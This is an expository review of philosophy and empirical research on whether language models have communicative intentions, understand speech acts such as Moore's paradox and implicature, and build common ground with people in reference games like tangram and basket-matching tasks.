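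Stone and Stojnić also distinguish intentions from goals. Following Bratman and others, they hold that someone who intends to do something is committed to it and normally stops considering options that conflict with it, even if one of them might be better. It is not clear that a system trained to choose whatever scores best makes any such commitment. Even if it did, it could be aiming for a reply that raters would like, without aiming to change what this user believes. Stone and Stojnić also doubt that Grice's further requirement, that the speaker intend the hearer to recognize the speaker's intention, would make sense as a constraint on how training scores text.

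This is a good reply to the argument from optimisation, but it does not show that models lack communicative intentions. A system need not aim at what it was selected for. When Maggy tells Ken about the rain, for example, she is thinking about his umbrella, even though evolution favours leaving descendants.

The research on rhymes also provides some evidence of commitment, since a model that has settled on "rabbit" as the rhyme chooses the words before it to fit. But that commitment lasts only one line, and the agents in Yao and colleagues' purchasing game sometimes dropped plans they had just agreed on.

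A more direct test would look for a state representing what a particular reader is supposed to believe. Researchers could change the intended belief from "it will rain" to "the museum has closed" and see whether the model tells Ken in a suitable way, such as by writing in German if he reads only German. To test Grice's further requirement, they would also need to vary whether Ken can tell what the model is trying to do. If he is likely to take the message as a joke, for instance, the model should make clear that it is serious.

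## Whether tests can tell understanding from fluency

Most people who work with a language model cannot examine its internal states, so they have to judge its understanding by what it writes and does. One way is to give it a test designed for people. Psychologists tell children a story about Sally, who puts her candy in a box and leaves the room. While she is away, someone moves the candy to a basket. The psychologists then ask where Sally will look for it. A child who says she will look in the box has kept track of a belief the child knows to be false. A model that gives the same answer may have arrived at it in some other way.

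### Why a correct answer may not show competence

In 2023, some researchers found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did very well on false-belief stories and suggested that theory of mind had emerged in them spontaneously. *ToMBench* (2024) reports that sceptics replied by comparing the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. *FANToM* (2023) cites evidence that models' reasoning about other minds was not robust, including a paper by Tomer Ullman in which models failed after trivial changes to the stories.

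A model may pass a test because the test was in its training data. The Sally-Anne story appears in many books and papers, often with the answer. New stories can rule this out, but a model may also have learned a rule that works on the usual questions and little else. In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, Bonard gives the example of image classifiers that detect cows well on grass but not on other backgrounds. BERT, an early language model, seemed to match people on a standard test of language understanding, but it did very poorly when researchers changed the wording slightly, because it had been relying on keywords that happened to go with the right answers.

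A model may work out the right answer and still not use it. It might correctly answer that Sally thinks the candy is in the box, but then fail to tell her that the candy has been moved when its task is to help her find it.

### Bonard's proposal

Bonard starts from Grice's idea that people communicate by recognising each other's openly displayed intentions. Suppose Adrien asks Pauline whether Joe brought beer to the party, and she says, "He forgot his wallet." Adrien expects her answer to be relevant, so he infers that Joe brought none. ChatGPT-3.5 drew the same inference when Bonard tried it, but one correct answer could be luck. Bonard proposes a more systematic method:

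1. Use the best available theory of human communication to list the mental capacities it requires.
2. Find or design experiments that reveal each capacity.
3. Give those experiments to the AI system, adapting them where necessary.

If the system does as well as people, this counts as evidence that it and people can genuinely communicate.

Each step is hard. Bonard thinks a theory of the required capacities must explain what it takes to mean something by a sign, follow principles such as relevance, share common ground, know what words literally mean, infer what a speaker leaves unsaid, and master concepts. Theorists disagree about all of these, and no set of tests covers them. Bonard therefore expects evidence to accumulate gradually. Similarly, someone with top marks in several English exams is surely proficient in English, even though proficiency has no agreed definition.

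Weizenbaum could settle whether ELIZA understood language by pointing to its code, but Bonard notes that a modern network's code does not show what the network has learned, or whether training gave it goals beyond completing text. Researchers have since found ways to read and alter some of a model's internal states, but these methods do not yet replace behavioural tests.

One objection is that Block's lookup table, which retrieves stored replies, would pass the tests. Bonard answers that the tests should examine the steps between hearing and answering, for instance by measuring response times. But a bigger table could also store suitable delays. Only looking inside the machine could then tell the table from a system that understands, and Bonard allows for this by counting activity inside brains and artificial networks as behaviour. The method is therefore less purely behavioural than it first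 appears.

Another difficulty is that some communication may require feelings. A grieving person may want a friend to understand how the grief feels, not just know about it. Bonard accepts that the method might never show that a machine has this kind of understanding, but thinks most theories of communication do not require it.

### Moore's paradox

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that is harder to pass by recognising familiar words. It uses the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence can be true, since it often rains without people knowing. But nobody can sensibly assert it, because a speaker who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does. To see what is wrong, a listener has to consider what the speaker is doing as well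 as what the words mean.

Zheng and colleagues began with 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed." They turned each into three sentences and attributed them to a fictional speaker called Robin:

- "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

Twelve models judged whether what Robin said made sense. Eleven were open models of modest size, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model answered both with reasoning, where it works through the problem in writing first, and without. Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentence most often, Moore's sentence less often and the contradiction least often, which is the same order people put them in.

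The researchers then changed the wording but not the situation. They rephrased the second half, for example as "but I don't think it is", or put other material between the two halves. No family of models accepted the new versions more often than the original, although a few individual models did. The models were evidently doing more than recognising a familiar string of words.

Next, the researchers kept the wording and changed the situation. A teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", so she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This makes sense because she is reading the first half, not asserting it. For comparison, Robin also says an ordinary sentence in the classroom, and a version of Moore's sentence that is not on her worksheet, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that."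 The table shows how much the classroom setting changed the models' average acceptance, in percentage points.

| What Robin says | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, with the first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| An ordinary sentence | +6 | +15 |
| Moore's sentence, with nothing read aloud | −4 | +10 |

The last row is the most useful comparison. The models may already have accepted most of the ordinary sentences, leaving little room for an increase. They had plenty of room to accept "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" more often, but with reasoning on they did not. So they responded to whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it, and the classroom didn't make them accept just anything.

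These results are good evidence that the models take the speech act into account, but they do not show how. A model could produce all of them from a memorised rule that sincere assertion implies belief and reading aloud does not. Moore's paradox is famous, and Moore's name appeared in more than 89% of the Qwen models' and Haiku's written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues therefore also tested whether the models' judgements came from thinking about what a speaker in Robin's position would say.

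### The Rational Speech Act framework

They used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical version of Grice's idea that listeners reason about speakers. It has three parts. A literal listener, L₀, considers only whether an utterance u would be true in each possible state s. A speaker, S₁, chooses an utterance that will help the literal listener identify her actual state. A pragmatic listener, L₁, then works backwards from the utterance to the states in which such a speaker would have chosen it:

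L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) ⟦u⟧(s)
S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(log L₀(s | u))
L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) S₁(u | s)

P(s) is the probability of the state before anyone speaks, and ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if false. ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose Robin can say "It is raining", "It isn't raining", "I don't know whether it's raining", or Moore's sentence. She is in one of the four states below, which are equally likely at the start. The table shows what happens when she says "It is raining."

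| Robin's state | Literal listener's probability for the state | Probability that she says it in this state | Pragmatic listener's probability for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining, and she has evidence and believes it | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| It is raining, but she has no evidence and no view | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| It is raining and she has evidence, but she believes it isn't | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
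| It is not raining, and she is reading a line aloud | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"It is raining" is true in the first three states, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 1/3. In the first state, Robin has nothing else true to say, so her chance of saying it is 1. In the second and third, she could also say that she doesn't know, or say Moore's sentence. Each of these is true in only two states, so each is more informative. Her chance of saying "It is raining" in the second or third state is therefore (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/4. The pragmatic listener compares 1, 1/4 and 1/4 and concludes that Robin probably believes it is raining, although she has not said so.

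This basic version gets Moore's sentence wrong. It lets the speaker say the sentence in the second state, where it is true, although this is the case Moore found absurd. It also prevents her from reading the sentence aloud in the last state, where it is false. Zheng and colleagues fixed this by replacing truth in the speaker's equation with a rule about what a speaker may say in each kind of act. Someone reading aloud may say what is printed, whether or not it is true. For assertion, they considered two rules, one that people should assert only what their evidence supports and another that they should assert only what they believe.

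The rules differ in the third state. In one example, a glass skywalk has passed its inspections, but Robin still expects it to give way under her. Under the evidence rule, she can say, "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is." Under the belief rule, she cannot assert that it is safe, but she can assert that it isn't.

### Speakers and listeners that do not match

Zheng and colleagues asked each model to rate how likely Robin was to say each sentence in 12 different states. Separately, they gave it a sentence and asked how likely each state was. If a model interprets sentences by reasoning about speakers, it should respond to Moore's sentence by rating as likely only states in which it would expect Robin to say it.

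The two sets of ratings mostly did not match. In the speaker's role, most of the models followed the belief rule. They predicted that Robin would say the skywalk was unsafe, and most of them ruled out Moore's sentence in that case. But when the same models were given Moore's sentence to interpret, they treated the skywalk case as a possible explanation.

The size of the mismatch depended on whether reasoning was on. With reasoning off, models acting as the listener judged 2% to 34% of the states in which they would never say Moore's sentence as the speaker to be possible, depending on the model family. With reasoning on, this rose to 27% to 58%. The opposite error, rejecting the sentence where the speaker would have said it, was less common and changed by at most 11 percentage points. Only K2 36B-A4B gave matching answers in both roles in every state, with and without reasoning.

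This is weaker evidence against the models than it first seems. A sensible listener allows for speakers who follow different rules, so it may accept an explanation that would not apply to its own speech. The comparison also has no human baseline. People might expect Robin to call the skywalk unsafe and still understand her if she said Moore's sentence.

The models' written reasoning supports the researchers' interpretation somewhat better. The researchers analysed 1,741 samples of it. When Robin had no particular context, the models stated the rule about assertion or named the paradox, then rejected the sentence, in 70% of the samples. When the context made the sentence acceptable, the models usually found another reading of it, such as a report of what was printed. None reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, written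 reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so this evidence too is only suggestive.

Relying on a remembered rule can still cause trouble. In the skywalk case, Haiku mentioned the rule in every sample and rejected the sentence in about half of them, although it made sense in context. A programmer whose tests suddenly pass for no obvious reason might say, "It's fixed, but I don't believe it is." An agent that only notices the paradox will miss that she wants it to keep looking.

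### Implied beliefs and their cancellation

Knowing a rule about assertion is also less useful when a partner's meaning changes during the conversation. Pauline's remark about the wallet carries an implicature, something a speaker suggests without saying it. Speakers can cancel an implicature. If Pauline had added, "Luckily, Anna lent him some money", Adrien would have had to revise his interpretation.

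*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow such changes. In one example, Bo offers Aya help, and she says she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, implying that Bo could buy them. Aya adds that Cai must have got round to it by now, which makes it less likely that Bo's help is needed.

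The researchers collected 271 items like this and had linguists check them. Some came from recorded telephone conversations and newspaper articles, and others from short dialogues in existing tests. They showed each model the belief b and asked whether it was true or false, first after the original utterance u and then after the cancelling remark x. The model passed an item if:

P(b | u) > P(not b | u), and
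P(b | u, x) < P(b | u).

To succeed on an item, the model had to rate the implied belief as more likely than not at first, then lower that rating. Ninety English speakers rated the same items for comparison. The table shows the share of items on which people and the best model in each case succeeded.

| | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Short dialogues: recognised the implied belief | 91% | 81% |
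| Short dialogues: recognised it and updated | 90% | 76% |
| Telephone conversations: recognised the implied belief | 78% | 60% |
| Telephone conversations: recognised it and updated | 72% | 40% |

Models did much worse on the telephone conversations, which are closer to what an assistant handles. The gap between models and people is approximate because the researchers scored the two differently. They counted a person's rating as recognition if it was above that person's own average, while a model had to prefer "true" to "false". They also averaged the ratings of several people for each item.

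High scores can mislead. Some items tested the inference from "some" to "not all". For example, someone who says that some places charge a tax implies that not all of them do. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got all of these items right even when the researchers removed the utterance as a control, so those answers could not have come from inferring what the utterance implied. The implied belief was also the right answer on every recognition item, so a model that always answered "true" would have scored perfectly on them.

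Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. On the telephone conversations, GPT-5.4 kept its view after an irrelevant remark 96% of the time, but passed the cancellation test only 32% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because a model that ignored every new remark would score 100% on keeping its view, whereas passing the cancellation test required a model to recognise the implied belief first. Nearly all the leading models did so less than half the time on these items, so many of GPT-5.4's failures may have occurred before the cancelling remark. On the cancellation half of the test alone, the best model scored 84%, compared with 92% for people.

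### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. For example, Adrien might infer that Joe brought no beer, which shows the first ability, but still not buy any on the way to the party, which would have shown the second. Researchers can usually assume that a person with one ability also has the other. Riemer and colleagues argue that most tests of language models make the same assumption without checking it.

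They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, the number of points that a player falls short of the best possible response:

regret = Σ (rₜ* − rₜ)

Here rₜ is what the model earned in round t and rₜ* is what the best response would have earned. Llama 2 70B predicted its partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had acted on these predictions, its regret would have been about 0.05 points a round. Its actual regret was 0.97, roughly the same as choosing at random. Even when a newer model, Llama 3 70B, was told what its partner was about to do, its regret was still 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple program that learned the game from scratch.

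These are old models, and training them to reason changed the pattern. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.07 against partners who always repeated the same move, but its predictions were right just 64% of the time, and it would have done much worse if it had relied on them. A model can therefore act well while predicting poorly, as well as the reverse. The small DeepSeek-R1 played unreliably when the partner responded to its moves, with a regret of 0.91 in one such version of rock, paper, scissors.

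Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, apply the same idea to language. A speaker asks, "Can you open the window?", but the handle is broken, and the right response depends on who knows that. If only the listener knows, the speaker is making a request, and the listener should tell her that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker is probably asking whether the window will open despite the broken handle. Lombardi and Lenci report that GPT-4o-mini, the model they tested, often chose actions that did not fit these beliefs. It is a small model from 2024, so the test's design is now more informative than the result.

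More recent work still finds a gap. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a deeper problem than leaked test questions. *DialToM* (2026) points to two further benchmarks on which leading models tracked mental states but failed to act on them. *ToMAS* (2026) cites results in which models scored above 80% on questions about how a shared task worked, but below 40% on questions about what their partner knew. These models lacked the knowledge they would need to act well.

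*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test. Several agents work in a simulated house. They can enter different rooms, know different things and can send only a few messages. One agent might put a bowl on a table that another cannot see. The agents succeed if the objects end up in the right places, and afterwards each one answers questions about what the others know. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, to make sure that moving around the house was not the obstacle.

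On the 150 hardest tasks, none of the seven leading models succeeded on any task in all three attempts, but they correctly answered an average of 45% of the questions about their partners' knowledge. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the task score requires three successes in a row, while the question score is an average over single attempts. Gemini Pro had the best score on the questions, and its fairer figures are 6.7% for tasks and 63.3% for questions. The gap is still large, but the hard tasks came from a process that deliberately built on earlier failures by leading models. On the standard tasks, Gemini Pro did better at acting (39.2%) than at answering questions (27.5%), while o3 did better at answering.

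Success at a joint task does not prove that an agent is thinking about its partner either. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) warns against treating better coordination, frequent mentions of the partner or accurate predictions as evidence that a model attributes mental states. For example, an agent that sees its partner carrying a plate to the table can predict the next moment by assuming that the partner will continue. The study therefore scores predictions in two ways, one of which gives no credit for recognising what the partner is already doing. Riemer and colleagues are less concerned about this, because they care whether a model adapts to its partner and think it can do so without explicitly representing the partner's mind.

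### What a convincing test must vary

Each of these studies rules out some ways of passing without understanding, but none rules out all of them. A convincing test would have to vary at least:

- the wording, while the situation stays the same
- the situation, while the wording stays the same
- whether the model sees the utterance at all, since it may be able to guess the answer without it
- what each partner knows, including what each knows about the other
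- what the partner says next, with some remarks that should change the model's mind and some that should not
- the partner, with a score for what the model does as well as for what it says.

Suppose a user who is sorting receipts with an agent says, "I can't find the ones from March." If the agent understands this as a request for help, it should look for them however she phrases it, but not when the same sentence appears in an old email she has asked it to file. If it knows they are in a folder she has not opened, it should tell her where they are. If she then writes "Never mind, they were in my bag", it should stop, but a remark about lunch should not change what it does. Testers would also need to see what human assistants do in the same situations. For longer conversations, they could compare real pairs with pseudo-pairs, made by combining the words of people who never spoke to each other,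 to check whether partners were really adapting to one another.

### Which views would accept such a test as proof

Passing the tests would not convince everyone. Bonard's method assumes functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. A follower of Grice who accepts functionalism could treat a pass as strong evidence that the agent has communicative intentions. But Bonard thinks we can be only as confident in that conclusion as we are in the theory and the tests. Searle would reject the inference, since the man in the Chinese room could pass by following his rulebook.

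Most of these tests also fall short for intentionalists who accept the method, because the tests examine how a model interprets Robin, Aya or somebody asking about a window, whereas Grice's definition concerns what a speaker intends. A model might understand other people's intentions well and have none of its own. The simulated house is more relevant because its agents have to decide what to tell their partners.

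Interpretationists would come closest to accepting the test as proof. On their view, if attributing beliefs and intentions to the agent predicts what it does across all these variations, the agent has them. Davidson would also require a shared world and the right history of learning words.

People who think that speakers must be accountable for what they say would not accept passing a test as sufficient evidence of understanding. The results on Moore's paradox are a good example of what Leighton calls norm-sensitivity. The models can often tell what an assertion requires of someone else, but this does not show that they are bound by the same requirement.

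On Stone and Stojnić's account, the agent's words have meaning whether or not it passes the test. A test that varied the partner and scored the agent's actions could also show that the agent met Strasser's minimal conditions for joint action, without settling whether the agent means anything by what it says.

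## Whether people and models build common ground with each other

Testing a single remark shows little about how two partners communicate over time. Colleagues who deal with the same faulty printer every morning can soon say "it's done it again" and be understood, but a visitor would not know what they meant. In experiments, psychologists gauge how much common ground two people have built partly by how much they can leave out and still understand each other. Researchers have recently begun to run these experiments with a language model as one or both partners.

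### How people shorten a description

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) introduced the version of the reference game that most later studies copy. Two people have the same set of tangrams, figures that combine simple geometric shapes and have no ordinary names. One person, the director, has the figures in a certain order and describes them so that the other, the matcher, can arrange hers the same way. They repeat the task several times with the same figures, in a different order each time.

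The first round is slow. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one pair used 54 words and six turns for a single figure in the first round, 11 words by the third, and four by the sixth. The wording also typically changes from a detailed description to a short label. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a director who starts with "a dog smiling and looking left with its tail pointed up" and ends with "happy dog".

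In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called this kind of agreement a conceptual pact. A pact is temporary and specific to particular partners, while a convention in Lewis's sense is shared by a community. Many researchers use "convention" for both. Speakers tend to keep a pact even when a less specific name would do, so they may still say "happy dog" when the set has only one dog, but they may drop the pact with a new partner.

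Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs regard the shortening as joint work. The director offers a description, and the director and matcher repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. Michael Schober and Herbert Clark found in 1989 that overhearers, who took no part in this process, identified the figures less well than the matcher did, although they had heard every word.

*From partners to populations* (2021) gives a mathematical account of why descriptions shrink. It describes a speaker much like the one in the Rational Speech Act framework, for whom words also have a cost. In a simplified form, the value of a description u is:

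V(u) = ln P(the partner picks the right figure | u) − c × (number of words in u)

Suppose the value of a description is the natural log of the probability that the matcher understands it, minus 0.1 per word. The director can say "happy dog with its tail up" or "happy dog". At first, the matcher would understand the long version with probability 0.9 and the short one with probability 0.5. Their values are −0.71 and −0.89, so the director uses the long one. Each time it works, the matcher has more reason to connect every part of it with this figure. Once the probabilities have risen to 0.95 and 0.9, the values are −0.65 and −0.31, and the short version is better. Without the penalty for length, the long version would still have a slightly higher value, however often the two had played.

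### A basket game with a model in either role

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the game with people and models in every combination of roles. (An LVLM is a language model that can also take in images.) They used pictures of baskets instead of tangrams. The director had 12 baskets in order, and the matcher had the same 12 plus four others, so that the last few matches would not be too easy. The partners typed freely to each other for four rounds and kept the same roles. The model was GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off so that it would reply at a conversational pace. The human players knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, but not which.

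| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 |
| Model | Model | 18 | 92% | −5.3 |
| Model | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 |
| Person | Model | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 (not significant) |

Pairs of people ended above 90% and used fewer words each round. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket, and a director in another pair referred to "the one we worked hard on last time". No pair that included a model improved significantly.

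When the model directed a person, it used about twice as many words as two people did, and it kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked. Some human matchers asked questions at first and then seemed to give up. When a person directed the model, the pair used more words and turns than any other kind of pair. Model matchers often repeated a whole description back or ended a turn by asking for confirmation, where a person would have typed "ok". They did this even though the researchers had told the model to be concise and to confirm only when necessary. The model treated every exchange as if it needed the level of confirmation that Clark and Brennan describe for directory enquiries.

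Accuracy collapsed under model directors partly because, after the first round, the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Even a matcher who understood every word would then have put them in the wrong places. The accuracy scores therefore combine misunderstandings with the model's ordering errors. The needless new details and the abandoned questions are better evidence that the partners were not building common ground.

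### A tangram game with alternating roles

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, used a simpler game and got a different result for pairs of models. Each pair saw a grid of ten tangrams and played 50 turns in five blocks, each covering every figure once. The partners swapped roles after each turn. The director described one highlighted figure in a single message, the matcher chose a figure, and both then learned whether the choice was right. The model was GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting.

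| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy at the end | Words per description, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two models | 56% | 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and a model | 54% | about 70% | ended at about 30 |

Pairs of models improved quickly, reaching 86% by the second block. They also reused more of their earlier wording than people did, but their descriptions hardly got shorter. The mixed pairs improved a little on every measure but still ended well below the level at which two people started. In the transcripts, people often proposed a short name for a figure and the model did not adopt it, which may be one reason.

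This resembles what happened in Hanabi and Overcooked, where agents trained with copies of themselves did much worse with people. But the models in the tangram game had no training for it. They developed a shared way of talking from what they read within a single session.

### Why the two experiments disagree about pairs of models

Pairs of models fell from 92% to 77% in the basket game and rose from 56% to 99% in the tangram game. Their starting points explain part of the difference, since pairs at 92% have little room to improve. The games also differed in at least four other ways.

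Feedback may matter most. A model that chose the wrong tangram immediately saw which one the director had meant, and the description and the answer stayed in its context for the rest of the game. If its partner later used nearly the same words, the model only had to look them up. In the basket game, by contrast, the partners had to work out from the conversation whether a basket was in the right place.

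Swapping roles would help in a similar way, because each model could reuse as director the words it had just received as matcher. The tangram game also highlighted one figure at a time, so a director could not lose its place, whereas the basket game gave the director a sequence of twelve to follow.

Zeng and colleagues ran the basket game with reasoning off, then reran it with two models at other reasoning settings. With low or medium reasoning, accuracy was at least 91.7% in every round. With high reasoning, it dipped to 83.3% in the third round and ended at 100%. They see no evidence of growing common ground, since accuracy did not rise steadily. But accuracy started so high that it had little room to rise, and the decline seen with reasoning off had disappeared. They ran each setting at most twice, so this is only a hint that the original decline depended on switching reasoning off.

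Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and they may not get the same scores, since the results were sensitive to settings. A newer model might score much better by keeping to the list of baskets, without adapting to its partner any more than GPT-5.2 did. Anyone who repeats the basket game should therefore score the order of the descriptions separately.

### Whether the trouble is that words cost a model nothing

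Neither experiment gave the models a reason to be brief. Speaking takes a person time and effort, but a model makes no comparable effort, and training on human ratings tends to make replies longer. When c is zero in the equation above, nothing favors shortening "happy dog with its tail up" to "happy dog". This explains the length of the models' descriptions well, but it doesn't obviously explain why people failed to understand them.

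Jones and colleagues tested this in a second experiment by instructing GPT-5 to describe figures by analogy, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. A first description might begin with "leaping dancer" and list several details, and by the fifth block only "leaping dancer" would remain. Mixed pairs now wrote messages about as short as those of human pairs. They were slightly more accurate than mixed pairs with the original instructions but still far less accurate than human pairs, and they reused less of each other's wording.

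Two models with the same instructions were both brief and very accurate. The researchers had adjusted the instructions by watching pairs of models play, which makes this result less impressive. Still, it shows that short descriptions could work between models when they did not work between a model and a person. With the new style, 59% of the people who played with the model believed their partner was human, compared with 12% for the original version and 84% for real people. Users evidently can't judge how well a partner understands them by how human its messages look.

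Telling a model to be brief is different from training it to be as brief as its listener allows. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, did the latter with Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model. Their method works like this:

1. A speaker model and a listener model play a repeated game with four images.
2. For each target, the speaker produces four descriptions, and the listener guesses an image for each.
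3. The best description is the shortest one that led to a correct guess. The researchers pair it with every description that was longer or that failed.
4. They train the speaker to prefer the best description in each pair.

Suppose the speaker offers "dog", "brown dog", "brown dog on a sofa" and "animal by a window", and the listener guesses correctly only from the middle two. Training then favours "brown dog", the shorter of those two, over the other three. The speaker learns to reuse words even though this rule doesn't reward repetition, presumably because the listener has seen the earlier rounds and can guess correctly from part of an old description when a new one of the same length might fail.

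The trained model then directed human listeners. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and success rose by 16%; with tangrams, the figures were 29% and 27%. By the end, people also responded faster to it than to a version trained only for success. That version was more accurate, but its messages got 7% longer over the game. When the researchers rewarded only brevity and used another model as the listener, accuracy dropped almost to chance.

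A model can settle on short names that people understand if its training rewards both success and brevity. But the model did all the describing, and the person only clicked on images. The person could not ask questions or suggest better names, and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs thought this kind of exchange was central to how people agree on names. Vaduguru and colleagues add that brevity can conflict with other aims. For example, a model that recommends a product in very few words may leave out something the buyer needs to know.

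### Whether models keep track of their partner

Two people who have never met might both call a figure a dog, so using the same words shows that partners have adapted to each other only if strangers would match less often. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared real pairs with pseudo-pairs.

One study used recordings of 42 pairs of people playing a game with a board of 20 coloured tangrams, and adapted the game for 45 pairs of GPT-5 models with high reasoning. To make pseudo-pairs, it matched rounds from one real pair with rounds from another that concerned the same figure at about the same stage of the game, with a similar number of turns and the same outcome where possible. It then combined the words of one player from each pair. Both players had talked about the figure before, but not to each other.

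Among people, roughly one turn in five contained wording that both partners shared. Shared wording almost never occurred in pseudo-pairs, and the odds of it were about seven times higher in real pairs. Among the models, about 98% of turns contained shared wording whether the pair was real or not, which suggests that a copy of GPT-5 would have said much the same thing to any other copy.

This is a good reason not to treat matching words as a sign of a conceptual pact between models. It is weaker evidence that the models had formed none:

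- The models' turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with seven for people, so nearly any two of them would have had a phrase in common. A measure already at 98% has no room to show an effect of shared history. When Wang and colleagues counted how much wording the partners shared, real pairs of models came out modestly ahead in the middle of the game.
- The models had fewer chances to form a pact. Their sessions stopped as soon as one of them gave away a figure's label, so they mentioned each figure 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people.
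- Human pseudo-pairs had to match only on the outline of the figure, whose colour or size could differ, while the models' had to match on the exact piece. That probably made the human strangers' wording look less alike.

The models identified the right figure in 95.0% of rounds and people in 99.8%, but the models became more likely to fail as a session went on. This happened even with high reasoning and alternating roles, so neither can fully explain why the models improved in Jones and colleagues' tangram game. People averaged 3.93 turns per figure over their first 20 rounds and 2.56 over the whole session, while the models took about two turns throughout.

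Other evidence suggests that models use the history of a game. Jones and colleagues found that directors generally reused more of an earlier description if it had worked. However, the model directing a person reused about as much either way. When instructed to write in a humanlike way, it reused more after a success, but its human partners still often chose the wrong figure.

A model could also remember which names worked without keeping track of who knows them. Replacing one partner halfway through would be a simple test. A person who knew about the change would expect to have to explain "happy dog" to the newcomer. If a model in the same position went on saying "happy dog" without explaining it, it would have learned the game but not which partner knows the name.

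### Whether people and models see the figures differently

Jones and colleagues favour the explanation that partners need to see the figures in a similar way before they can agree on names. Pairs of people described a tangram by analogy alone 68% of the time, for instance as an ice skater. Pairs of models did so 5% of the time and otherwise described its geometry, with or without an analogy. In the game that Wang and colleagues studied, people might say "the batman" while the models produced "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

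A pact between people seems to involve more than a label. Ji and colleagues had 151 pairs play a reference game. Before and after the game, each player separately described other figures that the pair never discussed, and their descriptions were more alike afterwards. The increase was small, about 0.03 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, and it is not certain how much of it came from the figures the partners had discussed repeatedly. But it suggests that when two people agree to call one figure a man, they also become more likely to see a man in other figures.

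Two copies of a model share their training, so they probably share any peculiarities in how they see a figure, while different models may not. In a few extra runs of the basket game, Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and with Claude Opus 4.5. The pairs with Gemini fell to 50% by the last round, and the pairs with Claude never scored above 62.5%. All three models are capable and fluent in English, so the low scores fit the idea that partners must see things alike. But the models also had different reasoning settings, and one or two runs per pairing is very little evidence.

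This explanation also accounts for the experiment with brief, humanlike messages. The instructions changed how GPT-5 described a figure but not what it saw, and "leaping dancer" helps only if the matcher sees a dancer in the same figure. Vaduguru and colleagues gave their tangram model an advantage by adjusting its image-processing component with people's written descriptions of tangrams before it played any training games. The model then did well with human listeners.

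None of these studies separates seeing a figure differently from seeing it badly. Researchers could check by giving people and models the same descriptions before any game and asking which figure each one fits. If a model chose the same figures as most people did, the way it sees them could not explain the poor accuracy of mixed pairs. On present evidence, the descriptions are long because length is not penalized, and differences in how partners see the figures are the most plausible reason for the poor accuracy of mixed pairs. Whether models track particular partners remains open, because the best study of this used a measure that could not detect it.

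### Solving puzzles with and without a shared view

People and agents usually have to change something together, not just identify pictures. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tests them on such a task. A helper sees a pattern of four pieces, and a worker must recreate it from a set of 24. They can communicate only by typing. In half the sessions, the helper also receives a snapshot of the worker's board whenever the worker reports a move. The same pieces recur across four puzzles, so the partners can settle on names for them.

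Forty people played with GPT-4.1, half as helper and half as worker. Pairs solved more puzzles when the helper could see the board. With or without this shared view, they did not get significantly better from one puzzle to the next, although people who helped with a shared view did use fewer words. The study had no pairs of people and relies on earlier research for comparison. GPT-4.1 is older than the models in the basket and tangram games.

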